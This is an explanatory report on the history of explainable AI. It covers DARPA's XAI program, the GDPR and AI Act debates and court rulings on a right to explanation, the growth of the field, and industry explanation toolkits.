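Testing the claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong requires comparing people with and without explanations, both on cases the AI gets right and on cases it gets wrong. Rutgers had done this in earlier work with non-experts and ordinary photos. According to Folke and colleagues, saliency maps made people better at spotting the network's errors, while examples made them better at recognizing when it was right. So the claim may hold for saliency maps but not for explanations in general.

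Evidence that explanations improve people's work is sparse. Among the studies above, only Charles River's measured how well people did a job together with the AI. Gunning and Aha reported halfway through the program that SRI International's explanations had "substantially" improved users' performance on questions about images and films, but gave no figures. Oregon State and Rutgers mostly measured whether people could describe, predict or judge the AI. These abilities should help people use an AI well, but they don't always improve together. Oregon State's participants could describe the program better without predicting it more reliably.

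The participants mostly fit DARPA's definition of an end user, since experienced players know strategy games and radiology residents know x-rays. But none of these experiments involved the intelligence analysts and drone operators who had motivated the program, although one team, PARC, planned to have them evaluate its system.

Another concern is that 85 percent of the 12,700 participants worked without supervision. In Charles River's study, participants gave up their wrong beliefs only after an experimenter led them through the explanations, and online workers on their own had no one to do that.

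Oregon State found a weak benefit from saliency maps in a game, and Rutgers found that adding examples to saliency maps for x-rays had no reliable benefit. The teams used different test problems, so these results don't show that reward bars are better than examples.

Even the individual studies lack the comparison DARPA had planned with a state-of-the-art system. Oregon State's control group used the same program as the other groups, without the explanations, and Charles River compared its players with themselves. Turek did report that, as of September 2020, a person using Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding tampered image classifiers did better than the best automated systems alone, but he gave no result for the same person without the tool.

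## Did European law create a right to explanation?

DARPA's teams built explanations for people who use AI systems, while the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, protects people affected by those systems' decisions, such as someone refused a bank loan. Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years over whether the GDPR entitles these people to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that it does, provided that a computer effectively made the decision and that the decision seriously affects them.

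### The provisions in dispute

The GDPR's articles bind companies and public bodies. Its recitals are introductory paragraphs that give the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

The first disputed article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that lets a model refuse applicants would most likely rely on the contract exception. It must then at least let applicants ask for a human to step in, give their side, and contest the decision,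 but the article does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes such decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them the decisions' significance and expected consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide this without being asked when it obtains their data. Under Article 15, a person can ask for it at any time.

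Recital 71, which is not binding, repeats the safeguards from Article 22 and adds an explanation of the decision reached. It is the only passage that plainly mentions such an explanation, as the binding passages use a vaguer phrase.

### The argument of 2016 and 2017

In June 2016, two months after the European Parliament approved the law, Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the law would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Both worked at Oxford, Flaxman as a statistician. They presented the paper at a machine-learning workshop on interpretability in New York, according to a footnote in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* (2018). They described the law as a large challenge for industry and an opportunity for computer scientists to design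 algorithms that can be explained.

Their claim went further than the binding text. Articles 13 to 15 require information about "the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system. Their abstract also omitted the word "solely", which limits Article 22 to decisions based only on automated processing. The article doesn't apply if a loan officer seriously considers the model's output and then makes up her own mind, however much the model influenced her.

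The best-known rebuttal, also from Oxford, was Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". On their reading, a person can learn how a system generally functions but can't demand the reasons for a specific decision. They pointed out that an earlier draft had included an explicit right to an explanation, which was left out of the final articles, apparently on purpose.

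That history is strong evidence against reading the right into Article 22, because lawmakers who drop a safeguard from a list presumably don't want courts to put it back. The general reading also suits Articles 13 and 14, because there is no decision to explain yet when the bank collects the woman's data. Article 15 is harder to read this way, because she can ask for the information after the bank refuses her. The three articles use the same phrase, which favors giving it one meaning, but what counts as "meaningful" could still depend on when she asks.

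How much she would learn under the general reading depends on the model. If the bank uses the short scorecard described earlier, a general account of the rules is enough, because she can apply them to her own file. If the bank uses a neural network, "we consider your income, debts and payment history" may be a fair general account, but she would learn almost nothing from it about why she was refused. The general reading is therefore least useful for the systems that caused the worry.

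Later in 2017, Selbst and Powles replied to both papers in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 grant a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". They wanted courts to interpret the right flexibly and functionally, and said the information should at least enable a person to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law.

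The text supports this reading well. The woman has a right to contest the decision, and she can hardly do so without knowing what it rested on. The reading also means that the word "meaningful" adds something to the requirement. Its weakness is that the bank can't tell from such a flexible standard what to write. A list of SHAP values, a counterfactual and a paragraph of plain English might all pass or all fail, depending on the reader.

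Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, focused less on whether the right existed than on whether it would help. They found the law restrictive, unclear and in places even paradoxical about when a person could claim an explanation. They also doubted that the explanations computer scientists were developing, partly in response to the law, would provide the "meaningful information" it called for. They noted that the EU's 1995 data protection directive had contained forerunners of both provisions, but even lawyers had hardly noticed them and people had almost never relied on them in court.

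Their doubts were strongest for some of the scandals that had made people want such a right. COMPAS, though American, is a good example. A judge makes the final decision, so a rule about solely automated decisions would probably not cover the score. Even if it did, an explanation of one defendant's score would not reveal the racial gap in error rates.

Edwards and Veale thought other parts of the GDPR were more promising, including certification, privacy by design and data protection impact assessments, which require an organization to examine the risks of its processing before it starts. The GDPR's text supports them on impact assessments. Article 35 covers important decisions based on automated processing, even if they aren't *solely* automated. It also places the work on the organization, whereas Article 15 helps only people who know they can ask.

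### How the dispute reached the laboratories

Researchers were already studying explanation when the GDPR passed, but the law gave them a reason to work on explanations for the people affected by decisions, a group that DARPA's program largely left out.

The clearest product of this debate is the counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three Oxford skeptics, developed it with Chris Russell in a paper from the same year as their rebuttal. They listed four barriers to opening the black box: no binding right to explanation existed, any such right would cover only a narrow set of decisions, complex systems were technically hard to explain, and companies had reasons to keep their algorithms private, such as trade secrets.

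They then asked what a refused applicant needs an explanation for. She may want to understand the decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a different result. They argued that none of these depends on knowing the model's internal logic. They also acknowledged a motive that had little to do with legal duty, which was to build the trust they thought was essential for society to accept algorithmic decisions.

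Computer scientists who weren't working on explanations also took notice. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how large cloud systems conflict with the regulation, listed "making unexplainable decisions" among the bad habits of system designers. It summarized the two Oxford positions and concluded that the debate over whether the law required interpretability had only just begun.

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) sorted the demands in the EU's texts by audience. It listed the Article 15 information as meant for individuals, with the goal of transparency. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators also recommended auditing algorithms to show that they work as intended and don't produce discriminatory or unjustified results, and the paper listed those audits as a matter for experts such as designers and certifiers. An engineer who built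 a single explanation tool for GDPR compliance could easily have served one audience and missed the other.

In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, a practical but non-binding guide. It divides explanations into six types, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organization made it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and how its use affects people. The woman refused a loan may want the reasons first, while someone who suspects discrimination needs the fairness explanation.

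While preparing the guidance, the two bodies put the question to citizens' juries, small groups of the public who heard from experts and discussed example cases. For medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, jurors mostly preferred accuracy to explanations. For recruitment and criminal justice, they cared more about explanations. This suggests that a single legal standard for all automated decisions would fit people's wishes poorly, though a few dozen jurors are a small sample.

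### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, took up the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

The first involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it didn't make decisions, because it only calculated the probability that a person would repay and the lender decided what to do. If the court had agreed, an applicant could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender would be responsible for the decision but usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

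In December 2023 the court interpreted Article 22 broadly. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, according to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing. The ruling removed much of the uncertainty that Edwards and Veale had complained about, at least for scores that lenders more or less follow, but it left open what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means.

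The second case came from Vienna. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a report for technology lawyers. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to disclose.

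On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge the automated decision". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or a complicated formula is not enough.

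The court's position is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. It found the right in Article 15, although that article doesn't explicitly mention an explanation, and it judged an explanation by what the person can do with it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had wrongly expected Article 15 to yield only a general account of how the system functions, but the right still covers only the limited class of decisions they described.

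The court also suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is nearly a definition of a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual alone might not satisfy the ruling, though, because it can leave out data that the model used.

A company can't automatically withhold information because it believes the information includes a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must give the material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer may never see the secret.

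That procedure might also help with faithfulness. The phrase "actually applied" is stricter than DARPA's requirement, since DARPA told bidders that an understandable rationale would do. The heading of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) lists checking the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case. A company that sends out a neat post-hoc explanation that doesn't match its model would therefore be taking a legal risk. The ruling sets no margin of error, so it is less clear how close an approximation has to be.

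The customer's experience also supports some of the doubts about individual rights. The Vienna court referred its questions in February 2022 and got its answer three years later. Few people will go that far over a €10 phone contract, or even a loan, so most of the benefit will have to come from companies changing their practices because of the ruling.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since written an explicit right to explanation into a different law, the AI Act. Article 86 of the act is headed "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making". The act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024 and sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

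| | GDPR, Article 15, as the court reads it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including a score that the decider draws on strongly | Ones that an organization takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect needed | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
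| Who explains | The company that processes the data | The organization that uses the system |
| What it explains | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Most importantly, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer reads the model's output, thinks it over and refuses the woman, she has no claim under Article 15 to the logic of the decision, but she might have one under Article 86. The bank would have to explain the officer's reasons too, since they are among the main elements of the decision. But explaining "the role of the AI system" could take only a sentence or two about how the officer used the score. It isn't clear that the bank would have to explain how the model arrived at the score.

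Article 86 also allows exceptions under EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Someone turned down by a model without human involvement would therefore mostly rely on the GDPR.

On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. A few days before that date, the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It neither amended nor postponed Article 86, which is in a later chapter. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows privacy law, confirms that the general application date remained 2 August 2026.

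The right in Article 86 may have no practical effect yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is one of those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

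The amended Article 111 helps the bank more. It applies the act to high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Read literally, this exempts a credit model that a bank buys in March 2027 and never redesigns, so the applicant might not get an Article 86 explanation from that bank even in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The omnibus also repeats that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, so the right the court recognized in 2025 doesn't depend on any of these dates.

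### The proposal to change Article 22

The GDPR's own rule may change too. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would amend the GDPR along with other digital rules. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks its progress. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the law would replace Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. Industry groups welcomed the change because they wanted it to be clear that a company may automate a decision under one of the exceptions even if a human could have made it.

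This dispute is mainly about when a company may use automated decisions, but it also affects what the company must explain, because the duty to give meaningful information refers back to the decisions in Article 22. If lawmakers narrowed the definition of those decisions, the right to an explanation would shrink too, even if Article 15 stayed the same.

The change met resistance among the member states. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise from their negotiations no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. This is probably the text that the Council, which represents the member states, circulated on 20 February 2026. The draft isn't a final position, and the European Parliament must also agree to any new law.

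In June 2026 the Council was still working on the text. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticized it from the opposite side to EDRi, arguing that the Council was cutting the articles and expanding the recitals, which would leave more to the regulators' interpretation. Relying on recitals can lead to disputes like the one over Recital 71.

Britain, which kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a law firm's copy of the text, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Among other things, an organization has to consider how far profiling determined the decision. A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends would probably not count as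 meaningful involvement, but it is less clear whether an officer who overrules it once a month would.

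## How did explainable AI grow from one program into a research field?

In 2016, eight days after DARPA published its call for proposals, McGill University in Canada ran a short news item titled *A new research trend?* It spelled out the abbreviation XAI for its readers and warned them that winning bidders would get procurement contracts and cooperative agreements, not grants. By 2019, advisers to the European Commission were describing Explainable AI as a whole field of research.

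### Counting the papers

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for exact phrases. They found "explainable artificial intelligence" in one work a year from 2004 to 2006, then in none until 2017. The table compares its later growth with that of the main competing phrase.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Interpretable machine learning" |
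|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 4 |
| 2017 | 2 | – |
| 2018 | 22 | 33 (including "interpretable artificial intelligence") |
| 2022 | 934 | – |
| 2023 | 1,274 | – |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 960 |

AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose about tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. But use of both phrases grew faster. In the six years after 2018, DARPA's phrase became about 90 times as common and the competing phrase about 30 times as common.

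These searches miss research that didn't use the phrase. Three of the five best-known explanation methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations) date from 2017, when the searches found only two works. None of the three papers has "explainable AI" in its title. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, has the same problem with its early years. It includes only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, possibly because researchers were not yet using the terms.

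Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to count the research. He searched titles and abstracts for about twenty terms, including "interpretability", "saliency", "feature importance" and "xai", and found 3,101 papers that matched at least two. After working through hand-made reading lists and following citations, he had 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. The search alone had found only about 60 percent of them, and Jacovi noted that the terminology is much more recent than the research it covers.

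Some of the growth is therefore older work under a newer name. It is hard to say how much, but relabeling can't explain all of it. If researchers had only switched from "interpretable" to "explainable", use of the first term would have stalled, but it kept growing quickly. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) ran a much looser search of another database, Scopus, and found 8,097 publications from 2025 alone with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. They wrote that "explainable" had overtaken "interpretable" in 2022, but also that "interpretable" had the highest count in 2025, so their figures don't settle which term leads.

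Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues searched Scopus in December 2019 and found a long-standing interest in interpretable models. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (2019), they concluded that interest in techniques for explaining AI had spread through the research community only from 2017. In September 2018, the abstract of *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, one of the first large surveys, still described a "young and rapidly growing body of research". By early 2021, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* could cover more than 70 surveys, most published since 2019.

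*Multiplex coupling* (2026), a study of how research fields cohere, uses explainable AI as one of its examples. It reports 3,628 English-language journal articles in Scopus from 2015 to 2025 with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in their titles. Their themes include brain tumors on MRI scans, COVID-19 on chest x-rays, plant diseases, remote sensing and financial fraud, often together with Grad-CAM or Shapley values. Much of the growth seems to come from specialists in other subjects who train a model on their own data and then apply a standard explanation method.

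In the same analysis, many groups of papers share keywords but cite different works. XAI therefore looks more like several fields with a shared vocabulary than a single field. This finding is somewhat uncertain because Scopus can record the same cited work in several forms, which makes groups look further apart than they are.

### Workshops, a debate and a conference

Researchers began to organize before DARPA published its call. In June 2016, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York hosted a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning, where Goodman and Flaxman presented their claim about the GDPR. Its organizers came from machine learning and used the word "interpretability".

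People close to DARPA's program brought the word "explainable" into the field. In August 2017, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Melbourne held a workshop on explainable AI. Its organizers included David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated DARPA's teams, and Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley team. Two years later, Gunning and Aha pointed to XAI-related workshops at machine-learning, AI and human-computer interaction conferences.

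Some people doubted that the subject deserved the attention, and in December 2017 a symposium at NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS), held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it is. Caruana's best-known example came from his work in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Patients with asthma died less often in the data because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, but a model would learn that asthma lowers the risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger, and the researchers noticed the problem only because one of their models consisted of readable rules.

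Kilian Weinberger of Cornell and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, argued instead that careful testing matters more than explaining a model's inner workings. The pneumonia case counts against this view, since a model with the asthma rule would have scored well on test data from the same hospitals. But testing can find such an error if someone thinks to test for it, for example by checking what happened to asthmatics who did not get intensive care. DARPA's rules had given its teams little reason to compare testing with explanations.

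Journals followed with special issues. *Applied AI Letters* devoted one to the results of DARPA's program at the end of 2021, and *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's oldest journals, published its own in 2022. Robert Hoffman, from DARPA's psychology team, co-edited the second.

In their retrospective, the program's managers still wrote that a separate XAI discipline might "perhaps" exist in the future. The first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence met in Lisbon in July 2023, and the conference is now held annually. XAI now has the usual institutions of an academic specialty, though much of the important work still appears at general machine-learning conferences and in medical journals.

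### Public money outside the United States

South Korea's science ministry moved first, and in 2017 it began funding a national project on explainable AI led by Jaesik Choi, a computer scientist then at UNIST, a technical university in Ulsan.

In 2019 the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, gave Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, about €2.5 million over five years for a project also called XAI. DARPA spent about as much on its program in two months of 2018. Giannotti planned to combine local explanations into a global one. In the loan example, her method would find a rule for each refused applicant, such as "refused because of high debt and a missed payment", and then merge thousands of these into a short set of rules that describes the model's overall behavior. This would fill a gap in LIME, since nobody can read thousands of separate explanations.

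Also in 2019, CHIST-ERA, a network of mostly European national research funders, made explainable machine learning one of the two topics of its yearly call for proposals. Projects in these calls bring together teams from several countries, each paid by its own national funder.

The shared name makes some influence from DARPA likely, particularly in South Korea, whose project began the year after DARPA's call. It is weaker evidence that anyone copied the program's design. The European Research Council funded one scientist's idea, while DARPA funded competing teams with an outside evaluator. European funders also had their own motive, because the GDPR was already in force.

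### Explainability as an official principle

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines made "explicability" one of four ethical principles and included explainability in one of their seven requirements. The experts wanted anyone whose life an AI system significantly affects to be able to demand a suitable explanation, at the right time and in terms they can follow. They accepted that a black box cannot always be explained, and in those cases they wanted other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor trace what the system did. They also repeated the idea from DARPA's chart that more explainability may mean less accuracy.

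A month later, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Under the principle on transparency and explainability, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The principles are not legally binding, but they resemble how the EU's highest court interpreted the GDPR in 2025.

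Both documents are mainly about people like the loan applicant, not DARPA's end users. A government could therefore adopt the research term "explainable" and still want something the best-funded research program was not designed to produce.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government and industry, came closer to a usable definition in September 2021. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, its researchers proposed four properties for an explainable system, which are easy to apply to the loan:

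- **Explanation:** the bank's system gives reasons with its output, whether or not they are good ones.
- **Meaningful:** the applicant can understand the reasons.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the reasons correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system works only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. A model trained only on people with salaries should decline to score someone who is self-employed.

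Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness, which DARPA's measures had left out. NIST distinguished it from the accuracy of the output, because a system can accurately explain a wrong decision. It also noted that its principles can conflict, since a fully accurate explanation may be too detailed for the applicant to understand. It applied the principles to people as well and concluded that human explanations are often inaccurate. NIST did not specify how accurate an explanation has to be, so a bank could not use the document to certify its system.

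### How much of this did DARPA cause?

When the program ended in 2021, Gunning, Vorm and two colleagues wrote that it had "certainly acted as a catalyst" for XAI research inside and outside the program. They gave no figures for the outside research. Three of the four had managed or evaluated the program, and the fourth had supported it as a contractor, so their claim needs checking against other evidence.

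DARPA's program had little influence on early XAI research. Jacovi found that XAI research outside computer science had its first big growth spurt in 2016, and DARPA's teams began work only in May 2017. The numbers were small then, so the spurt alone is weak evidence, but the most influential methods also came from outside the program. In Jacovi's collection, the five computer-science papers that other computer scientists working on XAI cite most often are those on LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and a 2013 paper on saliency maps. Four were public before the program started, and SHAP appeared in the month it began, from a university that was not on any of the teams.

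Existing research also influenced the program. Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, two of Grad-CAM's inventors, joined Raytheon BBN's team, and DARPA's slides from November 2017 list the method among that team's techniques. DARPA was partly paying people to continue what they were already doing, which is a sensible way to run a program but makes it harder to credit the program with the results.

The 11 developer teams were also too few to account for the number of papers on XAI. Even if each had published 25, their 275 papers would make up about 5 percent of Jacovi's collection. Annual publications more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, after DARPA's funding had ended. The program could have caused that growth if it had drawn enough other people into the field, but so could the spread of AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka associated the rise with transformer models, the type of neural network behind modern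 chatbots.

The other events of 2016 also show up in the citations. Jacovi's database oddly classifies Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the GDPR as mathematics, where it ranks third by citations from XAI papers in the same category. A rejoinder to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* ranks fourth among the psychology papers that computer scientists cite most.

DARPA's influence on the name is much easier to see. In 2018, Web of Science still had slightly more papers under "interpretable", but by 2024 it had about twice as many under "explainable artificial intelligence". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from DARPA's definition, although they found it incomplete because it mentions understanding and trust but not purposes such as fairness. The press also helped spread the name. DARPA's slides list 14 news articles about explainable AI from 2017, five of which name DARPA in the headline. DARPA chose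 the articles, so the list probably overstates its share of the coverage.

The program also made the problem look serious to outsiders. In *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, a paper for a business ethics course in Belgium, Otjacques (2017) listed DARPA's program first among three examples of the rising interest in explanation. He argued that the "simple fact" that such a famous agency had started the program showed that the problem was important. That argument was useful to researchers seeking money from universities or national funders.

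DARPA also connected people who might not otherwise have worked together. Its slides list more than 30 organizations on the funded teams, including universities in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto and Delhi, and most teams combined machine learning with work on how to present explanations. These collaborations may have been DARPA's most distinctive contribution to the research, because the popular methods mostly came from machine-learning groups, few of which would have paid for a year of experiments with users.

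"Catalyst" is therefore a fair description if it means that the program made the field grow sooner and under a single name. Without the program, most of the methods would still exist, probably under the name of interpretable machine learning, and the GDPR and the success of deep learning would still have created demand for them. The retrospective's other claim, that the program provided "the foundation" for later XAI research, is harder to accept, because hospitals and banks that explain a model today are more likely to use SHAP than anything the 11 teams built.

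## What did companies' explanation toolkits offer, and who used them?

SHAP and LIME spread partly because their inventors gave away working code. Between September 2018 and December 2020, five large technology companies packaged these and other methods into six toolkits. Some were free to download, while others worked only with models on the company's own cloud.

| Toolkit | Released | What it offered | Intended users |
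|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool (Google) | September 2018 | A visual display for changing cases, finding similar cases with a different result, and comparing error rates between groups | Non-programmers at first, then people with some machine-learning experience |
| InterpretML (Microsoft) | 2019 | Interpretable models, plus LIME, SHAP and other methods for black boxes | Practitioners and researchers |
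| AI Explainability 360 (IBM) | August 2019 | Eight methods, two measures of quality, and a guide to choosing a method | Data scientists, on behalf of several audiences |
| Captum (Facebook) | October 2019 | Integrated gradients and other attribution methods for networks built with Facebook's PyTorch software | Researchers and developers |
| AI Explanations (Google) | November 2019 | Feature attributions for models on Google's cloud | Business customers |
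| SageMaker Clarify (Amazon) | December 2020 | Attributions based on SHAP, and checks for bias, for models on Amazon's cloud | Data scientists at business customers |

Captum, Clarify and AI Explanations mainly made existing attribution methods easier to run. The other three toolkits took more distinctive approaches.

### Google: change the case and run it again

In *The What-If Tool*, the post that launched Google's tool, Wexler (2018) complained that investigating a model often meant writing special code, which kept non-programmers out. With the tool, a person could instead load a trained model and some data, edit one fact about a case, and see how the output changed.

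Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, demonstrated this on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gave one person a score of 0.336, below the cutoff of 0.5. Raising this person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991.

The tool can also find the most similar person in the data who got the opposite result. It picks an existing record, whereas Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method computes an imaginary applicant who may be impossible in real life. In the example, more capital gains could raise the person's score, but the very similar person the tool found had a higher score with no capital gains.

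A chart of the score against capital gains explained the puzzling result. The network had learned that small gains indicate a lower income than either large gains or none. A single attribution for capital gains would not have shown this.

The tool also helped people find bugs. One researcher noticed that changing a certain feature never affected the predictions of a model already in use, and traced this to an error that kept the feature from reaching the model. An engineer comparing two versions of a medical model found that the older one nearly always predicted higher values, because its code had swapped patients' first and last measurements. These are only anecdotes, but they are good evidence that the tool is useful for debugging, since both people found and confirmed a specific fault. Both knew their models well enough to notice that something was odd.

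Wexler and colleagues originally hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool. Testing showed that the audience would be more technical, because a user needs a trained model and a dataset, which a rejected loan applicant does not have.

### IBM: a different explanation for each person

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), IBM researchers Arya, Bellamy and colleagues argued that research on explanation was not meeting society's needs, partly because one explanation can't serve everyone. They offered a short decision tree for choosing a method. Its questions include whether someone wants to understand one decision or the whole model, and whether the model is already understandable or needs a post-hoc explanation.

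They illustrated the tree with three people at a bank:

- A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve Alice. The tree leads to a method that finds similar past applicants whom the bank approved.
- Bob, whom the bank refused, wants to know what he could change. The tree leads to a method related to counterfactual explanations, which identifies what was enough to produce the result and what had to be absent.
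- An executive wants to know whether the model is generally sound. The tree leads to a simpler model that imitates the complicated one.

This covers the applicant, whom DARPA's definition of an end user left out. But matching Bob's question to a type of method doesn't show that he could understand or use the answer. Arya and colleagues also expected that a data scientist would usually choose the method for the person receiving the explanation, so Bob would depend on the data scientist's guess about what he needs. Some branches of the tree ended in a question mark because the toolkit had no suitable method. The toolkit included a measure of faithfulness, but all its explanations were static, so Bob could not ask a follow-up question.

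Two years later, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reported on how people had used the toolkit. By 9 September 2021 it had 26,218 downloads, or roughly 1,000 a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people used it, because automated systems also download software, often repeatedly.

The most convincing case, because it measured a result rather than an opinion, came from a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read. IBM used an accurate neural network to train a tree that performed about 13 percent better. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. After an engineer controlled some of these more tightly, the number of wafers that met specifications rose by 1.3 percent. IBM did not name the company, and other changes at the plant may have contributed to the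 increase.

In a second, weaker case, a company's IT division had a model that sorted customer complaints with almost 95 percent accuracy, but people distrusted it because it could not explain its mistakes. Experts considered about 80 percent of the toolkit's explanations of these mistakes reasonable, compared with 40 percent for an earlier approach similar to LIME. An explanation can seem reasonable without being faithful to the model, so these figures don't show that the experts understood the model better.

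### Microsoft: a model that is its own explanation

Rich Caruana, who had argued for interpretability at the 2017 debate, was one of the developers of Microsoft's toolkit. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, offered post-hoc methods alongside what they called "glassbox" models, which are interpretable from the start. Their own contribution was the Explainable Boosting Machine:

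$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The model starts from a constant, $\beta_0$, and adds a contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features. $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. The loan model used earlier has this form, with the 10-point bonus as its only pair term.

The bonus stays visible as a separate term, unlike in SHAP. The explanation is also faithful, because the model adds up exactly these contributions to make its prediction.

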